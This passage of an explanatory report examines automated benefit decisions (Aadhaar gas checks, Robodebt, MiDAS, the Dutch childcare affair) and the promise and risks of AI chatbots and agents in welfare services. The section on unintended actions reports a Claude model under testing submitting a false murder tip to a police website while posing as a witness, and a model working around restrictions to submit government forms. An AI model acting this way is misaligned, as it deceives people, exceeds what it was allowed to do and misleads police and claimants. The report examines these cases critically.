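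By 19 September 2026, 89.9% of the country's 274.3 million household gas customers had completed the check, according to ministry figures in Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026). About 27.7 million had not, with less than two weeks left. Some of these were presumably duplicate or unused connections, and others will have finished in time. The ministry's percentage does not separate them from households that wanted the subsidy but could not complete the check. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains under the new rule. However, Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) reports an October notice from another ministry that accepts alternative documents. People can refuse the check under the gas rule, but they must then pay the market price, so only those who can afford it can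 easily refuse.

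## How did automated benefit decisions misjudge people?

Automated decisions can harm people long after they have received a benefit. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, and the MiDAS system in the US state of Michigan falsely accused at least 20,000 people of fraud. Both systems turned a mismatch between two sets of records into a debt, often because the person had not answered a message. In the Netherlands, a risk-scoring model selected some of the parents whom tax officials investigated over childcare benefits, but the law and how officials applied it determined the size of the parents' debts.

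### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help for those two weeks. Recipients reported their pay to Centrelink, the benefits service then run by the Department of Human Services (DHS). Employers reported pay to the tax office, but they only had to say which financial year it fell in, from July to June. The two sets of records could therefore disagree even when both were correct.

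Robodebt began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016 and ended in November 2019. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later called it "neither fair nor legal". The commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explain how it worked:

1. DHS obtained the pay that each employer had reported to the tax office.
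2. Software compared this figure with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.
3. If the two did not match, DHS told the person to go online and explain the difference.
4. If the person did not reply, could not disprove the employer's figure or agreed with it, the software divided the figure evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
5. In each fortnight where this average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment. DHS then raised a debt for the total and could add a 10% penalty.
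6. DHS deducted the money from current benefits, took tax refunds or sent in debt collectors.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The job then ended, and the person claimed a benefit from January to June and truthfully reported no pay. If the employer had given the whole financial year as the period of employment, the software divided A$26,000 by 26 and assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appeared to have undeclared pay in all 13 fortnights on the benefit.

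Suppose, for example, that the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a simplified version of the real rules. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the payment by A$450, so the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$6,435, even though the person owed nothing.

The annual total in this example is correct, but the timing is wrong. If the employer had given the real dates, all the pay would have fallen in the 13 fortnights before the claim and there would have been no debt. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But in an article for Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explained that such stable earnings are unlikely among people without standard full-time hours. Averaging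 is a particular problem for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Many people claim benefits because their work is irregular or has stopped, so averaging was least accurate for the people DHS used it on.

### From a reason to check to proof of debt

For years before Robodebt, DHS compared its records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to provide more precise pay details.

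Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Recipients had to disprove a figure that nobody in the department had checked. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although DHS had said on its website that people needed to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits.

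The debt notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount, and DHS also made it hard to reach a person who could. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* describes how staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The expected savings depended on minimizing contact with officials.

Many people never replied. DHS wrote to former recipients at the last postal address it held or through an online account they might have stopped checking. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

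Replying to the letter could also lead to a debt. It asked people to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. Someone might reasonably confirm a correct annual total, but DHS did not warn them that it would then average the figure. The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. DHS had not tested the screens with users before the national launch.

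Officials had known about the legal problem from the beginning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Two months later, ministers stopped raising debts based solely on averaged data.

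### The cost of Robodebt and the compensation

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion. It had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. Some of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts did owe money. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, when DHS recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount it had taken.

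The government announced refunds in 2020 and cancelled the unpaid debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million in compensation. Documents that the royal commission made public then supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, with up to A$475 million for compensation.

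People who paid a debt that was calculated by averaging their income and that they did not owe can receive A$1,750 without further proof. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

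Only people who registered can receive this money. About 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), far fewer than the number with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that many vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, especially because the first settlement had not required it. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

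Robodebt was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion in savings expected from the 2015 budget package over five years. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Robodebt calculated what people owed. Michigan's system also decided whether they had lied. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013 to run unemployment benefits and detect fraud. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge described a process that could run from the first suspicion to the collection of money without any official making a decision:

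1. The software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what claimants had said about their eligibility.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days for people who had chosen electronic messages and 14 days for those who used the post.
3. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also said the mistake was not intentional.
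4. It sent notices that stopped any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The difference between fraud and an honest mistake usually depends on intent, which MiDAS had no means of judging. It followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written. A claimant who received US$1,000 by mistake would have to repay only that amount, but a finding of fraud with the highest penalty would raise the total to US$5,000.

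The lead plaintiff in the federal case had received benefits in the first half of 2013 and had chosen email notices. In May 2014, almost a year after her benefits ended, the agency posted a fraud questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer. In May 2015, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded that she repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay US$28,380 in penalties. She accepted that the notices were in her account and that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails, because she was no longer claiming. The logic tree did not allow for such an ordinary reason for not answering.

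MiDAS may also have used a form of averaging. The agency found that another plaintiff had earned exactly US$733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014, and calculated an overpayment of US$362 for each of the 13 weeks. The judge saw this as evidence of "income spreading", a policy that a consulting firm had recommended for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. The plaintiff later admitted fraud in an agreed judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case shows how the calculation worked but not that she was innocent.

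State records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, a US$47 million system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. As a result, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

The published error rates for MiDAS range from just under half to more than nine in ten. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had re-examined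 by May that year. If it reversed the rest at the same rate, about 13,300 of these accusations were wrong.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a third figure, from the state auditor. Only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, which the article describes as a 92% error rate. However, people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, so appeal results do not give the error rate for everyone accused. A reversal also does not always mean that the original payment was correct, because some people had made an honest mistake and still owed the overpayment. Even so, an agency that reverses nearly half of its fraud findings has no basis for making them automatically.

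The auditor also found that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency's notices did not mention that people who had missed the appeal deadline for a good reason could still appeal. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to the auditor's figures in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

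Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle a separate lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review its past findings, and Michigan later passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that affected workers could sue the state for damages. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put their number at about 40,000. The Michigan Court of Claims has since approved a US$20 million settlement, according to news reports collected by the AI Incident Database.

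### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch affair, a risk model influenced whom officials checked, and a repayment rule determined how much a family could lose after a check. Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of a nursery or childminder, and parents pay the rest. The Tax Administration paid the benefit in advance and could later ask for contracts, invoices and proof that the parents had paid their share.

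From 2013 the Tax Administration used a model to give each application a risk score. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Staff manually checked the new applications with the highest scores, but they could not see why an application had scored high. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million.

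A high score did not create a debt, and officials found many of the affected families without the model. Fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and sometimes stopped benefits for every parent who used one. In one 2014 case, more than 200 families lost their payments because they used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven.

The repayment rule made even small gaps in paperwork ruinous. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year and the benefit covered €10,800, leaving the parents to pay €1,200. If they could document only €1,000 of their share, the Tax Administration could reclaim the entire €10,800. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would still have covered 90% of the €11,800 in documented costs, or €10,620, and the family would have owed €180. The Tax Administration read the law as requiring full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted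 this reading until October 2019.

Officials made the consequences worse by recording many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which excluded them from an ordinary repayment plan. Parents often could not find out which document was missing or what they had supposedly done wrong.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. That number includes people the model never selected, so it does not measure how often the risk score was wrong.

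### What a missing reply proves

In each case, officials started with evidence that could justify an investigation but could not settle its outcome. An annual pay total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, a mismatch in wage records does not show whether a person lied, and a missing receipt is weak evidence that a child never went to a nursery. Robodebt and MiDAS skipped the investigation if the person did not reply, and the Dutch repayment rule gave officials little reason to look for other evidence.

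Silence is evidence of wrongdoing only if guilty people are much more likely than innocent people to stay silent. Imagine that an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 300 were overpaid. Suppose 60% do not reply, about the same share as in the Robodebt pilots, because they have moved or no longer check an old account. If people who were overpaid are just as likely to reply as people who were not, 180 of the 600 who do not reply were overpaid and 420 were not. An agency that treats silence as an admission would be wrong about 70% of them.

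The rule does badly even if overpaid people are more likely to ignore the letter. If 90% of them ignore it, compared with 47% of the others, the number of people who don't respond is again about 600. About 330 of them owe nothing, so the agency is still wrong more than half the time.

Moving the burden of proof onto individuals also gives the work to the side with less information. DHS could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, while a former employee could only ask for them. Claimants under MiDAS also lacked information they needed to defend themselves. When Michigan's agency redesigned its fraud questionnaire, it removed the factual details of the accusation and the warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

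Automation made both problems larger. In Robodebt's first three target years, DHS identified 866,857 possible overpayments. That was about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times as many as its staff had been reviewing. In late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files staff had previously examined in a year. The additional cases were probably weaker, because staff had already dealt with those most likely to involve a large overpayment. DHS had to bring in many temporary workers to handle the enquiries, and their wages reduced the expected savings.

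Scale mattered less in the Dutch affair, where the model passed cases to staff instead of issuing debts. Officials there caused mass errors by treating everyone who had used a suspected agency as a suspect.

### Policy or technology?

Defenders of automation can argue that these were failures of policy, because the software did what officials had told it to do. The division of responsibility gives them a good deal of support:

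| | What the software did | What officials or the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compared records, averaged pay and calculated debts; sometimes deleted or duplicated income | Chose averaging despite legal advice, made recipients disprove the result and discouraged phone contact |
| MiDAS | Flagged mismatches, sent questionnaires and recorded fraud; sometimes lacked the relevant data | Wrote the logic trees, decided that silence meant fraud and set severe penalties |
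| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications, partly on citizenship | Chose the indicators, stopped payments to whole groups and demanded full repayment |

Income averaging would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct over Robodebt. One intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, only two of which deal mainly with automated decisions. Most concern how departments treat recipients, handle legal advice and respond to outside scrutiny.

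With MiDAS, too, having a person apply the rules did not improve them. The judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and noted that agency staff sometimes made fraud findings themselves by applying the same logic trees. The consulting firm had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated many of them. The firm had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants.

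Automation mattered as well as policy, because it made reviewing so many cases affordable. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, DHS would have needed about 43 years to work through the 866,857 cases from the first three target years. Staff had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income. The budget savings depended on skipping that check with recipients. Without automation, ministers would have had to pay for many more staff or drop most of the cases, and the bad rule would have reached far fewer people.

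Some of the errors were also ordinary technical faults. No minister asked for software that deleted declared income, and Michigan's agency had no reason to want missing data. Better testing could have prevented these faults, but it would not have prevented the A$5,850 debt in the averaging example, because the software that calculated it worked as intended.

More capable software would not have solved that problem either. A better model might have guessed from someone's work history that they earned nothing between January and June, but Australian law required DHS to use the person's actual income, and a good guess is not evidence of what an employer paid. In the Dutch case, removing citizenship from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but a family that officials selected for any other reason would still have faced a demand for the full €10,800. The Council of State's change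 of course in 2019 addressed that demand without requiring any change to the model.

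## Would AI agents remove the old barriers or add new ones?

AI agents could remove much of the reading, translating and form-filling that stops people from claiming benefits, but they would also give some people wrong answers that look official. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, the best government chatbots answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Almost all of this evidence is about chatbots that give information rather than agents that fill in and submit a claim.

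| Step | What an agent could ease | What it could newly get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the benefit | Explain the rules in plain words and in the person's own language | Tell an entitled person that they do not qualify |
| Applying | Fill in the form from speech or stored records | Misstate the person's circumstances, or submit the form too soon |
| Proving identity | Explain which documents count before the person makes a trip | Shut out someone who cannot log in to the agent |
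| Being assessed | Gather evidence and prepare the person for an interview | Leave out a fact that would have changed the award |
| Being paid | Send reminders and report changes | Report a change that did not happen |
| Contesting an error | Explain the decision and draft an appeal | Give a plausible reason that was not the real one |

### Finding out what one can claim

Most American states with a chatbot on their unemployment website use a simple one that matches questions to prepared answers. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, found chatbots in 25 states and asked each one how to file a claim, which documents to provide and whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Fourteen gave a useful answer to the first question, eight to the second and six to the third. New York's chatbot had won a national innovation award but could not answer any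 of the three. New Jersey's answered the question about documents with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which could make a newly unemployed person think no benefits were available.

Five of the 25 appeared to use generative AI, and they did much better. The researchers asked these five another 11 questions, some about specific sums and dates. Mississippi's and Indiana's chatbots each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three, for a total of 39 out of 55. None agreed with a user who insisted that being unhappy at work was a good enough reason to quit and claim benefits.

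Arithmetic and dates caused the most trouble. In Florida, a claimant's total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those in their best quarter. The state's chatbot explained this correctly, then said that US$7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was US$3,000, although the threshold was only US$4,500. Michigan counts earnings in the first four of the last five completed quarters, which for a claim in early 2020 means October 2018 to September 2019. Its chatbot listed the right five quarters but used the last four. Someone who earned most of their money in late 2018 could have wrongly concluded that they did not qualify.

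An agency can fix such errors by installing a newer model or by passing the calculation to ordinary software. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that language models can help turn benefit rules into software, but that they do better with simple rules and people must check the results. But claimants can only use the version the agency has installed, and Ho and colleagues found that these state chatbots had received little or no independent evaluation.

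New York City's MyCity chatbot is an earlier example of what can happen without enough testing. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer businesses' questions. It wrongly told landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, and suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. The chatbot was still online when the Associated Press reported on the errors in April 2024.

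Britain tested GOV.UK Chat much more thoroughly before making it widely available in May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope and leaves the rest unanswered. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, about 790 of every 1,000 such questions would get an accurate answer, 90 an inaccurate one and 120 none.

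Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers were therefore incomplete rather than false, but an incomplete answer can still mislead. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, describes asking whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The answer began with a confident "No", but the £35,000 limit applies to all taxable income, so someone with other income might have to repay. Further down, the chatbot did suggest checking. It also said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax, which can be wrong. LITRG's sample was small, but its results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%.

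Human advisers make mistakes too. Ho and colleagues cite a 1987 audit in which the American tax authority's phone line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9%, but callers waited longer and fewer got through. These figures can't be compared directly with the British ones because the questions and standards differed. Still, a chatbot that is right nine times in ten and takes about 11 seconds to answer could be a clear improvement on a phone line as overloaded as Missouri's.

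### Different answers to the same question

Inconsistent advice also existed before AI. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that applicants for American food aid complained that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently, and hoped a language model would make interpretations more uniform.

Tests so far only partly support that hope. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, gave models more than 22,000 computer-generated questions and compared their answers with official guidance. The models were generally accurate, but their answers varied widely in quality and some were badly wrong. According to one model, a pregnant woman could get a maternity grant in Scotland that is not available there. According to another, adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. These mistakes came from small models well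 behind today's best, and unlike GOV.UK Chat, the models did not draw only on official guidance. Accuracy fell when researchers made models give shorter answers, which is a problem for designers who want to spare people long explanations.

The answer can also depend on what a person asked earlier. GOV.UK Chat uses previous messages to interpret new ones, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance, says that clearing them before changing the subject makes answers more accurate. Two people could therefore type the same question and get different answers, and neither would have reason to suspect it because each would see only their own.

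### Would a caseworker notice the mistake?

A trained helper might catch an agent's errors before they reached a claimant. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, most of them difficult, about California's food aid. A randomly chosen control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%, so the results do not depend on the quality of one model.

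Caseworkers in the control group got 49% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 57% with the weakest chatbots, 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with nearly perfect ones. Caseworkers often rejected good advice, and on the hardest questions they chose the right answer only 65% of the time even when every suggestion was correct.

The caseworkers also accepted bad advice. On easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. The size of that fall is uncertain because only four easy questions appeared with a wrong suggestion. But the caseworkers struggled to judge the chatbot. How accurate they thought it was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it really was.

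On average, the chatbot's suggestions still helped. Across the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 18. If a chatbot were right on 90% of 1,000 such questions, caseworkers would answer about 315 more correctly because of its correct suggestions and about 18 fewer because of its wrong ones. In those 18 cases, the client would have received the right answer without the chatbot.

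The trial took place outside normal work, and caseworkers could not look anything up. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers also used a real chatbot in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, and that usage tended to decline. Claimants using an agent alone would know their own circumstances better than a caseworker, but most would know less about the rules. They would probably find it at least as hard to spot a wrong answer.

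### Languages, dialects and disabilities

An agent might replace a paid helper for people who cannot use an official website alone. Amol and Wanzare (2026), in *AI for eGovernance*, spoke to 17 users and support staff about services on eCitizen, the Kenyan government's main portal. The site is mostly in English, which many Kenyans learn as a third language, and it has no audio. One trainer had to read out the steps and complete forms for a visually impaired student. A first-time applicant for a student loan paid to use a cyber café because the form was too long and complex to complete on a phone. A tax support officer reported that more than half of the tax site's traffic came from cyber cafés, where attendants sometimes mislead people about the rules. Some students have lost their funding because of hurried data entry at these cafés.

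An agent that could listen, translate and read answers back might be cheaper and more private than a café attendant. Amol and Wanzare recommend such tools but did not test any. Kenya has more than 60 native languages, and researchers have built text collections for only a few, so the people who most need translation may get the least reliable translations. Some Kenyans also have no smartphone.

American services have language gaps too. Researchers at Rutgers University found that food-aid websites rarely offered a chatbot or help in Spanish. California's unemployment chatbot works in seven languages, but the questions Ho and colleagues published from their audit are all in English, so their results do not show whether Spanish speakers would get equally good answers. The Open Data Institute plans to add Welsh to its tests.

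To test a chatbot across dialects, auditors send it the same request in each dialect and compare the quality of the replies. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that auditors can test the real chatbot by hand, which is slow, or send many questions automatically to a copy, which may behave differently. A government that owns its chatbot can avoid this trade-off by giving testers direct access to it.

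Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes work on accessible design, but the published results for GOV.UK Chat do not give separate accuracy figures for disabled people or people who speak little English. An overall figure can hide a serious failure for a small group. If accuracy were 50% for one user in 20 and 92% for everyone else, overall accuracy would still be about 90%.

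### Actions the person did not intend

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how an AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid sending forms. The model found a page about a homicide with a form for tips. Posing as a possible witness, it wrote about seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site did not describe a suspect.

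The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them about the tip. The website that received it had marked it as spam, and it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company is changing its training to reduce this, and it has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

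These incidents do not show how often an agent would misbehave when helping someone with a claim, because Anthropic reported individual cases rather than a rate. But persistence would be a particular problem on forms that reject blank answers, as Universal Credit's does. A person who doesn't know last month's childcare bill has to stop and find it, while a persistent agent might enter a guess that the claimant would still have to declare true.

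Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces a benchmark that makes agents repeat tasks from business software. Agents completed the task in 36% of one set of 9,157 conversations in which a simulated user had to reply to the agent. The researchers chose this set to check the simulated users, so the figure is not a general success rate, and the tasks were not benefit claims. Still, it is far below the 90% that GOV.UK Chat achieves when it only has to answer a question.

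Ad Hoc, a company that builds government websites, suggests ways to keep people in control of agents in *Designing for delegation*. In one example, an agent renewing a business licence finds an outdated address. The owner could choose in advance whether the agent should stop, propose the new address for approval or update it automatically. Afterwards the owner would see a list of everything the agent had done, with buttons to pause the agent or reverse an action. Ad Hoc has not published a trial of these ideas.

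Reversing an action does not always undo its effects. When a Universal Credit claim automatically ended a family's tax credits, withdrawing the claim did not bring them back. An agent should therefore explain what will happen next and ask for approval before any step with legal consequences. But the trial with caseworkers suggests that many people would approve a form containing a plausible mistake.

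### Identity, assessment and payment

An agent could have warned families in Jharkhand that nobody in the household had linked an Aadhaar number and saved them a wasted trip to the shop, but it could not have made the scanner recognise a worn fingerprint. An agent might also move the identity check earlier in the process. GOV.UK Chat already requires a smartphone app and a government account, though users don't have to prove who they are. An agent that can see personal records or submit a claim would need stronger proof of identity, so someone who failed the check would also lose the agent's help with the later steps.

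At the assessment stage, American food-aid rules limit what AI can do, because only public employees may carry out certain parts of the work. Daw and colleagues conclude that AI could not completely replace the required interview but might shorten it. Their model suggests that to bring waits in Missouri below two minutes, the state would have to cut the length of calls by 75% without hiring anyone, or by 50% with 50 extra staff. These are large reductions, and in the Los Angeles trial chatbot suggestions barely changed how long caseworkers spent on each question. According to the same model, the state could reach the target without AI or extra staff by requiring renewals only once a year.

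An agent could also summarise a claimant's circumstances for the official who decides the case. Suppose a woman explains that she lost her job in March but still works a few hours when the shop is short of staff. If the agent records "unemployed since March", the summary is false, and an official who never sees the conversation has no reason to question it. She could later face a debt for undeclared earnings. None of the evaluations described here measured how often agents make this kind of mistake.

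Reminders may be the most valuable help an agent could offer once payments begin. An agent that monitored a claimant's online account could text or phone them when a message arrived and explain the deadline. This might have helped many people who missed messages from MiDAS or DWP. But if the agent could also report changes in the claimant's circumstances, it might mistake a one-off payment for a new wage and cause a cut in benefit.

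### Who pays when an official agent is wrong?

Someone who loses money because of wrong official advice often has no right to get it back. Ho and colleagues explain that in the United States, a person who relies on a federal official's mistaken advice generally cannot hold the government to it. Estoppel, the principle that would let them do so, usually applies only between private parties. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to apply it against the government in a dispute over benefits. The court reasoned that public money should not be spent because of an official's error, and that judges should not award money Congress has not authorised.

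A private company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Ho and colleagues expect American courts to reject similar claims over government chatbots. They see one possible exception in a 1997 case, in which an appeals court held the tax authority to its past statements. One factor in that case was whether the government had authorised whoever made the error, and an agency that programs and publishes a chatbot has arguably authorised its answers. But other courts have almost never followed that decision.

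In Britain, LITRG warns that taxpayers remain responsible for following the tax rules when they use GOV.UK Chat, and recommends taking screenshots of the answers. This is sensible, because users who clear old messages to get more accurate answers also lose their record of what the chatbot told them.

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone they do not qualify for a benefit worth £400 a month, and they apply three months later after speaking to an adviser. Unless the law allows backdating, the claimant loses £1,200. The department saves that money, so it has little financial reason to find such errors. Making the department liable for every wrong answer might lead it to withdraw the chatbot or fill every reply with warnings. A narrower remedy would be to treat the date of the wrong answer as the date of the claim, as long as the department keeps a record of the conversation that the claimant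 can use.

### Can the deciding agency's agent act for the claimant?

An AI agent run by the agency that decides a claim can help with many tasks where the agency and the claimant want the same result, such as completing the form, getting the bank details right and bringing the right documents to an interview. The agency also has the records needed to fill in answers and notice missing ones. Some officials, such as Universal Credit's work coaches, already both support and monitor claimants.

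A claimant's interests diverge from the agency's when the claimant could ask for more than the agency is offering or challenge its reading of the law. Before the Upper Tribunal rejected DWP's policy on backdating, an agent that followed it would have told some claimants they were too late to ask for an earlier start date. A welfare rights adviser could have told them to appeal. GOV.UK Chat has a similar limitation because it draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. Its answer can be accurate by the government's standard and still repeat a mistake in the guidance.

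Confidentiality is another difference. A claimant might ask an adviser whether a partner who stays three nights a week counts as living with them, before deciding what to put on the form. If they ask the department's agent, the question could become evidence in a fraud investigation. The claimant may therefore guess instead of asking, which makes an honest mistake more likely. Government Digital Service tells new users of GOV.UK Chat how it uses their conversations, but this explanation does not protect them as a confidential adviser would.

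American unemployment law addresses part of this problem by reserving some advice for civil servants hired on merit, a system meant to protect decisions from political pressure. The Department of Labor interprets this to include advice about whether a particular claimant qualifies. Ho and colleagues argue that Indiana's chatbot seems to have given this reserved advice when it told a user with US$7,000 in earnings that they met the first two requirements. They also acknowledge that, without proper testing, nobody knows whether the newly hired staff who often answer the phones would do better than the chatbot.

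The Government Digital Service is experimenting with agents that carry out tasks for users. A department could run such an agent for routine steps and tell people clearly that it represents the department. For advice on disputed entitlements and appeals, claimants would need independent help from a charity, for example, or from an agent run by a separate body with a legal duty to the claimant. That separation would have to cover data as well as management, because an agent that passed every conversation to the department would protect claimants little more than the department's own agent would.

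## Which alternative routes kept people from being shut out?

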